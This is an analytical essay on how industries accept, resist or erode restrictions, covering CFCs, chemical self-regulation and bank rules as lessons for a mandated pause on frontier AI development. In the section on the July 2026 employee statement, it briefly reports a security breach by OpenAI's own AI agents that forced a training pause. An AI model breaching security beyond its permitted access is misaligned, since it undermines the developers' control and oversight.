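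Other unions have opposed restrictions. In 1977 the United Auto Workers joined the carmakers in asking Congress to delay and loosen emission limits. In 1984 several unions and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobby, formed a committee that campaigned against cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions. The tobacco workers' union feared for its members' jobs, and the industry gained allies whom legislators trusted more than they trusted cigarette companies.

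Unions have been more willing to accept a threat to jobs when the hazard was killing their own members, as in the vinyl chloride dispute, than when it mostly harmed other people, as car exhaust and cigarette smoke did. The Sydney labourers also acted for other people, but during a boom that made other work easy to find.

A mandated pause makes this conflict worse. Miners can keep earning under a dust limit, but workers whose site must close may lose their pay. A government that wants their support, or at least their honest reports, could require someone to replace their lost wages. After the 2010 drilling moratorium, BP set aside $100 million for rig workers who had lost their jobs.

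### The AI employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to help build, with other countries, the technical and regulatory tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or threaten to stop work.

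The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). By mid-September, the count had fallen slightly to 1,293, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

They did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

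OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement committed it to very little. The company said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

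The statement has not clearly led any company to change what it does. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. The statement may have made it easier for them to agree publicly, but the breach had also given them a reason to. Perez noted that by early October, Congress had not created a federal mechanism for ordering an AI system to stop.

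The miners and builders got results by withholding work that their employers needed. Employees at AI companies have occasionally done something similar. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military AI contract and about a dozen resigned, after which Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days.

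The OpenAI threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and the board could meet their demand immediately. Many employees also had shares to sell in a deal that Altman's dismissal had put at risk. Because a pause could reduce the value of those shares, far fewer employees might strike for one. The 2026 signatories were also a minority spread across several companies, and if the staff of one company walked out, its rivals could pull ahead. Amodei could slow Anthropic down without a strike, but he faces the same competition.

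AI researchers may also become easier to replace. Coal companies needed fewer miners once they had better machines, and the signatories expect AI to take over some of their research. Threatening a walkout would probably give them more power before that happens.

Employees could also help enforce a pause by reporting violations. Some of them would know if a forbidden training run had continued, even when outside inspectors did not. The 1969 coal act protected the jobs of miners who reported unsafe conditions, and AI lab employees would need similar protection before a government could rely on them to come forward.

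## When do companies accept a restriction because it suits them?

A company can gain from a restriction on its own product if it has a replacement to sell and its competitors have to stop selling the product too. The best-studied example is DuPont, which opposed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than a decade, then supported a treaty to restrict them, and later gave them up. Researchers still disagree about why DuPont changed its position.

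### From aerosol cans to the ozone hole

A General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley developed CFCs in the 1920s. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so they replaced more dangerous gases in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

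In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, break apart there and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. At the time, nobody had measured any ozone loss.

DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years while the company and other producers paid for research. It also promised, in newspaper advertisements and congressional testimony, to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone (quoted in Brigitte Smith's 1998 study of the company's ethics). Like Ethyl, which made a similar promise in 1925, DuPont would judge the evidence itself.

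Some companies that used CFCs began giving them up before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and others followed. The EPA banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, which held prices down for years.

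In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the restrictions. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration had little interest in new limits and the Academy lowered its prediction to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped its research on substitutes.

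In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. EPA officials began to say that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, started their own assessment. They found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. That September, DuPont announced that it would support a worldwide limit on emissions.

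A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production from its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. In February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to keep its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise on 4 March but refused to stop production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, though it gave no date.

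### Why DuPont changed its mind

Heckert said the company had acted on the science. The timing supports him, since the announcement came only 20 days after his refusal in March 1988. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed money that week. That may be true, because DuPont had little money at stake. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales. At the 3% after-tax margin that Smith gives for the early 1980s, the profit would be $18 million.

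New scientific findings explain DuPont's 1986 decision less well. In its statement that September, the company said that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. It supported a limit because production was growing again and scientists might need decades to work out a safe rate of growth. For the previous decade, it had treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

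DuPont's behaviour tracked the threat of regulation over a longer period. The company studied substitutes in the 1970s while the EPA was threatening limits, stopped when the threat receded, and started again when it returned. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, told Grist in *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and its competitors ended their research within a year of the threat receding in 1979–80. The Academy did not lower its predictions of ozone loss until 1982, too late to explain that decision. Maxwell and Briscoe write that by 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

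Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, whereas DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would also require factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could afford. A company in that position could sell only a quarter as much at five times the price and still increase its revenue by 25%.

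Parson thinks this account gets the order of events wrong. He says DuPont had no proven substitutes in 1986 and that the crucial advances came only after governments had agreed to the 50% cut. He says the American producers "screamed bloody murder" during the treaty negotiations that they had accepted a freeze at most. He also rejects an older story that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and traces that story to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at DuPont's British rival, ICI. Maxwell co-wrote a paper that matches this description, but the 1997 study does not repeat the claim of a breakthrough.

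Some evidence also counts against Parson's account. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont patented a way to make HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 other patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), argued that if DuPont had really started work in 1986 and had products ready within three years, the problem must have been technically trivial. Parson, however, said that DuPont had identified the chemicals in the 1970s and then stopped, not that it started from nothing in 1986.

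A patent on a manufacturing process does not show that a chemical is safe to breathe or will work in a refrigerator. DuPont itself said it would need about five years for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. Its spending also supports Parson's view. Smith found that DuPont raised its research on substitutes to the company's normal level only after the treaty was signed. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts the spending at more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

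The hope of profit cannot explain the change by itself, because DuPont had much the same reason to want regulation in 1980. It already had the patent and was earning little from CFCs, yet it helped to found the Alliance that year. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. They could make money only if governments took CFCs off the market. The threat of regulation was therefore probably what made DuPont comply, and the substitutes gave it a reason to help shape the rules instead of fighting them to the end. The 1988 findings then led it to stop making CFCs sooner.

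Fear of lawsuits is the weakest explanation, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention it. A patient could hardly have proved that CFCs, rather than ordinary sunlight, caused their skin cancer. DuPont also kept making CFCs until at least 1995, which would have added to any liability. A lawsuit against the EPA by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, may have mattered more. The settlement gave the agency a deadline for deciding whether to restrict CFCs further.

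### Closing the market to outsiders

The aerosol ban had already cost American producers sales that their European rivals kept. In its 1986 statement, DuPont said controls raised "significant trade and economic equity questions" and would work only if countries cooperated. American officials were not sure that enough countries would cooperate. In March 1987, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked in *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* how likely the treaty was to take effect in time for the EPA's planned rules.

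The treaty's drafters dealt with this partly by delaying its start until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world CFC consumption, had ratified it. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect. They were later to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning goods made with CFCs.

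Suppose a country stays out of the treaty so that its factories can keep using cheap CFCs, and sells 70% of its refrigerators to members. Once the members close their markets, it loses 70% of its refrigerator sales to save on a chemical that makes up a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Every country that joins reduces the market left for those outside. A company in a member country therefore has less reason to fear that a foreign competitor will undercut it, although smugglers still brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s.

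The threat of trade restrictions was weaker against large developing countries, whose own markets were growing. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of all CFCs, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch, but refused to make chemical companies license the new technology, which protected DuPont's advantage. Richard Benedick (2005), the treaty's chief American negotiator, told the Senate that more than 180 countries had eventually joined. The fund and the trade restrictions both encouraged them to join, and it is hard to say which did more.

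### Responsible Care

Companies can also accept their industry's own code in the hope of avoiding a law. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that they appear in industries the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The American chemical industry was one. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

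The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

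*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. They then combined the plants' scores for each company and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

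The companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business. After that, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after the programme began, but members improved no faster than they had before. A stricter test, which compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, found no significant effect. Few companies joined or left, so that test could easily have missed a real effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed their progress.

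King and Lenox think some companies with poor records joined to look respectable, which made it harder for outsiders to distinguish them from careful ones. These companies had less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, because the association would not punish them for doing nothing. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

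Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, contrasts with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the operators of American nuclear plants set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. The nuclear operators were policing themselves, but a government agency could punish those who ignored their peers.

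The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, raised plants' toxic emissions by about 16% but reduced their accidents. Members had their own reasons to follow the safety advice, because an explosion destroys a company's equipment and makes the news, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution fell on other people.

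The association strengthened the programme after the criticism, and by 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes often rely on outside inspectors and on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners.

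### When large companies want the rule

Even a binding rule can be suspect if large companies support it. Suppose a rule requires every producer of a chemical to spend $50 million on tests. A company that sells 500 million kilograms over the product's lifetime pays 10 cents a kilogram, while one that sells 10 million pays $5 a kilogram. The large company might willingly pay the $50 million to drive the small one out of the market, and it could ask for more testing than safety requires.

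The CFC phase-out gave large producers some advantage over small ones. Falkner notes that companies needed large research budgets and a worldwide business to compete in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. In the match industry, by contrast, the Diamond company had given up its American patent on the safer substitute, so its rivals could comply too.

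A company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule is useful. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who gained customers when the legal shops closed. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind the ozone treaty one of "the green and the greedy". DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs helped regulators in a way that environmental groups could not, because it undermined other producers' claims that nobody could do without the chemicals. Honda had undermined similar claims by Detroit's carmakers. Six months after DuPont's announcement, the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out of CFCs for the first time, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000.

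The alliance helped the public partly because governments went further than DuPont wanted. The company had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. DuPont also lost customers it had expected to keep when electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned the process to need no cleaning. By 1991, DuPont's own substitutes were coming onto the market and it was urging the EPA to move faster. In 1992 President Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

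Governments would find it harder to make a mandated pause suit companies. DuPont could sell something else while it phased out CFCs, but a company that has to pause development may have nothing new to sell. A pause that spares products already on sale could still suit the companies that sell them, which is why critics suspect the motives of AI executives who ask for limits on their own industry.

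A company that helps to write a rule can also steer it towards its own products. Chemical producers favoured substitutes that closely resembled CFCs, and Falkner found that industry and government officials largely ignored warnings that these might need restricting too. HCFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs. HFCs did not damage it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty has ended about 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). However, governments later had to negotiate a second phase-out for HFCs, which DuPont also supported, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

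## Which restrictions on finance held, and which wore away?

Restrictions on finance have tended to wear away, sometimes years before they were repealed, because a bank can often turn a forbidden transaction into a permitted one by rewriting the contract. A company that gives up CFCs, by contrast, has to change its equipment. Two restrictions that held were the March 1933 order that closed every American bank and the limit on Wells Fargo's size, which the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, imposed in 2018 and lifted in 2025.

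### The bank holiday of 1933

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound one cannot repay everybody at once. On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks because one in Detroit was about to fail. Depositors elsewhere feared their own banks would be next and rushed to withdraw cash. The public's holdings of cash rose by $1.78 billion, about a third, in four weeks (Silber, 2009, *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*). By 4 March, every state had closed banks or limited withdrawals.

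Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933. He closed all the banks from 6 March, and Congress approved the closure three days later in the Emergency Banking Act. A bank needed a government licence to reopen, much as some products need approval before sale. The first banks reopened on 13 March, but 4,215 banks, with deposits of nearly $4 billion, were still shut on 12 April.

Banks had little reason to resist. Many had already closed, and the rest faced a run if they stayed open. Closing all the banks at once also kept any one of them from looking insolvent, as it would have if it had closed alone. The licence was also valuable because, under the new act, the Fed could issue emergency currency against a licensed bank's assets and the Treasury could arrange new capital for it. The regional Federal Reserve Banks worried about losing money on such loans, so Roosevelt promised to ask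 Congress to cover their losses. The *New York Times* reported that some bankers thought the government now guaranteed deposits in licensed banks, "not officially but morally". By the end of March the public had returned two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn.

Nobody could have examined thousands of banks properly in a week. The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore doubted that the holiday achieved much and credited the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's later inflationary policies. Silber replies that the Dow Jones index rose 15.3% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the holiday. That was about twice the normal variation over eight trading days. He attributes this to depositors' trust in the guarantee, whatever they thought of the inspections.

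### The cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018 the Fed ordered Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level. *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (Schroeder and Anand, 2025) puts the cap at $1.95 trillion. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank had already paid $185 million in penalties in 2016.

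To get the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, then have an outside reviewer check the work. It also had to replace three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Fed decided when the work was good enough, and it didn't lift the cap until June 2025. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) noted that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the bank's management, its board and strict supervision. The seven years show how slowly a large company can reform itself, even when delay is very expensive.

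For a rough estimate of what the cap cost Wells Fargo, we can compare it with Bank of America, whose assets grew by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo had grown at the same rate, it would have ended 2024 with about $840 billion more in assets. Assuming steady growth and an annual profit of 1% of assets, the cap cost it nearly $30 billion in lost profit, though its damaged reputation might have slowed its growth anyway. By comparison, Wells Fargo paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices.

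Wells Fargo could not evade the cap by relabeling its assets, because the cap covered all of them, including loans, bonds, buildings and the assets of its subsidiaries. To get below the limit, the bank had to sell assets or turn customers away, as the Fed intended. The Fed averaged the total over two quarters, so shrinking for a day at the end of a quarter would not have helped. The bank could still expand businesses that need few assets, such as advising on mergers. In April 2020 the Fed made one exception, for emergency pandemic loans to small businesses, but the bank had to wait for the Fed to grant it.

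### Glass-Steagall

In June 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds (called underwriting). It barred commercial banks from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing in securities. By the 1980s large companies were borrowing less from banks and selling more securities to investors, and the banks wanted some of the underwriting business.

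Several banks asked the Fed whether an affiliate would be "engaged principally" in securities if underwriting was only a small part of its work. In 1987 the Fed voted three to two that it would not be, provided that underwriting brought in no more than 5% of the affiliate's revenue. The chairman, Paul Volcker, voted against. The investment banks' trade association sued to keep the new competitors out and lost. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% from 1997, and also let affiliates underwrite corporate bonds and shares.

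The limit was looser than it looked because revenue from dealing in government bonds, which banks could do freely, counted towards the total. An affiliate that earned $50 million from underwriting and nothing else would break the rule. If its parent moved a government bond business with $950 million in revenue into the affiliate, underwriting would fall to 5% of the total, and the affiliate would comply without underwriting any less.

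In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance company that also owned a large investment bank. The law gave the new company, Citigroup, at least two years to sell the insurance businesses that a bank could not own. Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in November 1999, before that time ran out, although by then banks had been underwriting securities through affiliates for more than a decade.

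The law wore away through reinterpretation, as officials allowed more and more under the same words. Opponents find this kind of change hard to stop because no legislator has to vote for it and each step is small. In the 1980s the investment banks fought the changes in court because they had money at stake. Once they wanted to merge with commercial banks themselves, the law had few rich defenders left.

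### A moratorium on the regulator

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. An airline might use one to fix the price of next year's fuel. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but in the 1990s banks arranged more and more of them privately. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, asked in a published paper whether its rules for private derivatives needed to change. The CFTC's head, Brooksley Born, had not yet proposed any restriction. The same day, the Treasury secretary, the Fed chairman and the head of the securities regulator said they had "grave concerns".

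They had a legal reason as well as a dislike of regulation. Federal law prohibited trading most futures, a type of derivative, outside an exchange. If the CFTC decided that some private contracts were futures, the party losing money on such a contract might have claimed that it was void and refused to pay.

That September Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with huge positions in private derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed persuaded a group of banks to put about $3.6 billion into it. The next month Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from issuing rules on private derivatives until the end of March 1999. Like the saccharin moratorium, this one restricted the regulator rather than the industry. Federal preemption of state AI laws would similarly restrict the states.

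Born left in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which barred the CFTC from regulating most private derivatives between large institutions and overrode state gambling laws that might have voided them. The face value of private derivatives grew from about $80 trillion at the end of 1998 to more than $600 trillion by mid-2008, though face value greatly overstates the money at risk. In September 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold derivatives that insured other companies against losses on mortgages. Congress brought most private derivatives under regulation in 2010.

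Nobody knows whether Born's inquiry would have prevented AIG's losses. The kind of derivative that ruined AIG was still rare in 1998, and she might have decided not to regulate it. But the moratorium and the 2000 act kept the CFTC from acting on what it learned as the market grew.

### The Volcker rule

The Volcker Rule, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law, barred banks with insured deposits from proprietary trading (betting on prices with the bank's own money) and from owning more than a small part of a hedge fund or private equity fund. Banks could still trade to serve customers (market-making) or to protect against losses (hedging).

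These activities can look identical. A bank that buys $100 million of bonds on Monday and sells them on Thursday may have been holding inventory for customers or betting that the price would rise, and only the trader's intention separates the two. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades that it had described as hedging.

Five agencies had to agree on the details, which took until December 2013. Banks had until July 2015 to comply with the trading ban, a year later than first planned, and until 2022 to give up some fund investments that were hard to sell. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The agencies had presumed that a position was proprietary trading if the bank held it for less than 60 days, but in 2019 they replaced this with a presumption that positions held for longer were not. They relaxed the limits on funds in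 2020.

The rule still changed what banks did. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan closed or sold trading desks openly dedicated to betting with the firm's own money. The rule had less effect on bets made by desks that also served customers.

### The capital proposal of 2023

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and past profits, not from depositors or lenders. A bank with $100 in loans, $92 in deposits and $8 in capital can lose $8 and still repay its depositors. The bank lends out its capital like the rest of its money rather than keeping it in a vault. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans.

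In July 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed, American regulators proposed raising these requirements by about 16% for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The increase for the eight largest would have been 19%, taking the bank in the example from $8 to about $9.50. The proposal would have completed the American version of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital.

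The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks, started an advertising campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame" that September. Less than a week later, industry groups sent regulators a letter alleging breaches of basic legal duties (National Mortgage News' *Banking industry goes on offensive against Basel III endgame proposal*). Center Forward, a non-profit group that would not name its donors, ran an advertisement during a televised football game with nearly 20 million viewers. It told viewers that "unnecessary capital rules" would raise the price of everything they bought (American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*). The Bank Policy Institute also threatened to sue and hired the prominent lawyer Eugene Scalia to prepare the case.

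In September 2024 Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, announced that the rise for the largest banks would be about 9% and that many smaller ones would be exempt from most of the new rules. Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Fed lawyer, called it "a nearly complete surrender" in Axios' *Behind Wall Street’s big win with regulators* (2024). The regulators never formally proposed the 9% version. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Michelle Bowman took over Barr's post.

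In March 2026 the regulators formally withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed lowering capital requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026). Fed staff expected a cut of 4.8% for the largest banks, according to *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Other estimates range from 2.4% to 6%, apparently because they count different changes. A bank that must hold $100 billion now would have needed $119 billion under the 2023 plan and would need about $95 billion under the 2026 plan. Banking Dive reported that Barr, still a governor, cast the Fed's only vote against the new plan and warned of a worldwide "race to the bottom".

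That September the campaign group Better Markets sued the Fed, alleging that Bowman had broken the law on rule-making by discussing the open proposals privately with bankers (Price and Schroeder, 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). In November the Fed asked the judge to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to adopt the rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Banks were still asking for changes, including to a requirement to hold capital against unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time (Portfolio, 2026, *Lazít a Fed*).

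The change of government explains much of the shift from a rise to a cut. But the officials who made the original proposal were still in charge when the figure fell from 19% to 9%, so the campaign, the threat of a lawsuit and objections from outside the industry probably explain more of that drop.

### Lobbying by mortgage lenders

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2012) examined whether the American mortgage lenders that lobbied most before the 2008 crisis were also the most careful. If they were, their lobbying against financial rules would have done less harm. Two of the best-known lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions of dollars between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis*.

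The economists combined records of what lenders lobbied about with data on those lenders' mortgages from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitisation (bundling loans and selling them to investors) made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending and the share of loans they securitised also grew faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in areas where these lenders had expanded faster.

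They also measured abnormal returns on the lenders' shares, meaning the part of a price change that movements in the whole market do not explain. If the market falls 4% and a share that normally moves with it falls 10%, the abnormal return is −6%. Lobbying lenders had negative abnormal returns during the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and positive ones when the government announced its bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

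These associations do not prove that lobbying caused the risky lending. A lender that had already decided to make risky loans had more to lose from a strict law, and so more reason to lobby. Large lenders may have been more likely both to lobby and to get a rescue. The late-payment figures cover whole areas, so some of the borrowers who fell behind may have been customers of other lenders. The study also cannot show whether the laws that the industry opposed would have prevented the losses. Igan and colleagues claim only that their findings "suggest" politically active lenders contributed to the crisis. The findings are still good evidence that the companies with the most influence over mortgage rules were not the safest ones.

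### Were the rules badly designed?

Banks had some fair objections. Most of the big American firms that failed or needed rescuing in 2008 did not combine commercial and investment banking, the two businesses that Glass-Steagall had separated. Bear Stearns and Lehman were mainly investment banks, Washington Mutual was a mortgage lender, and AIG was an insurer. Citigroup, the main counterexample, did combine them and needed $45 billion of government capital.

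In 2018 Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou found that, as a side effect of the Volcker rule, corporate bonds under stress had become harder to trade because the banks it covered did less market-making. Banks complained that the rule was too complicated, although some of the complexity came from exceptions they had wanted.

The industry's broadest claim about capital was probably its weakest. If shareholders expect a 10% return and other funding costs 4%, replacing $1.50 of deposits with capital would raise the costs of the bank in the example by 9 cents a year for each $100 it lends. That would hardly change the price of milk, which the people in the football advertisement were worried about. But the 2023 plan raised requirements by much more for some loans than for others. Housing advocates and some Democratic senators objected to the extra capital for mortgages with small down payments,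 and the regulators dropped it. Barr also admitted that the regulators had not balanced costs and benefits well enough.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, compared the revised 9% rise with expected rises of less than 1% in Britain and 5.6% in the EU. The comparison is incomplete, because a country whose banks already hold more capital needs a smaller rise. A better argument is that lending can move to companies outside the rules. Non-bank lenders made about half of new American construction loans by January 2026, according to *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements* (Getlen, 2026). The regulators said in their 2026 proposals that earlier reforms had contributed to such shifts. They could also respond by regulating the non-bank lenders. *Courting Crisis*, a post by Kress and other academics, argues that the proposed cuts would substantially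 weaken the protection against bank failures.

### Why some restrictions lasted

| Restriction | If officials did nothing | Could banks relabel the activity? | Did banks need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, 1933 | Banks stayed closed | No | Yes, to reopen |
| Wells Fargo cap, 2018 | The cap stayed | Hardly | Yes, to grow |
| Glass-Steagall, 1933 | The ban stayed | Yes, by changing an affiliate's mix of business | Yes, and the Fed granted it |
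| Private derivatives, 1998 | Trading continued | Yes, by calling contracts swaps instead of futures | No |
| Volcker rule, 2010 | The details remained unsettled | Yes, as hedging or market-making | Not for each trade |
| Capital proposal, 2023 | The old requirements stayed | Partly, by moving lending outside banks | Not for each loan |

Delay hurts a company when a restriction stays in place until officials lift it. Wells Fargo could gain nothing by stalling, because the cap would still be there the next year. In 1998 and 2023, by contrast, nothing would change until the regulator finished a new rule, so the banks benefited from delay. They only had to hold out until Congress intervened or a new government appointed someone more sympathetic.

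Glass-Steagall shows that requiring permission protects a restriction only while the regulator supports it. The law would have stayed in force if nobody acted, and banks had to ask the Fed before they could underwrite more. But most of the Fed's governors wanted to approve the requests, and the phrase "engaged principally" gave them room to do so. The Fed would have found it harder to reinterpret a limit on total assets, because changing a published number is an obvious concession.

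The two restrictions that held also faced much weaker opposition. The bank holiday rescued the banking industry, and many banks reopened within a week. Wells Fargo was a single disgraced company, and its rivals gained customers while it could not grow. The capital proposal threatened all the largest banks, which gave them a reason to fund a campaign together. The Fed has never tried to cap the size of every large bank for seven years, as it did with Wells Fargo, so its success there may be weak evidence of how long an industry-wide cap would last.

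## How has the AI industry responded to proposals for a binding pause?

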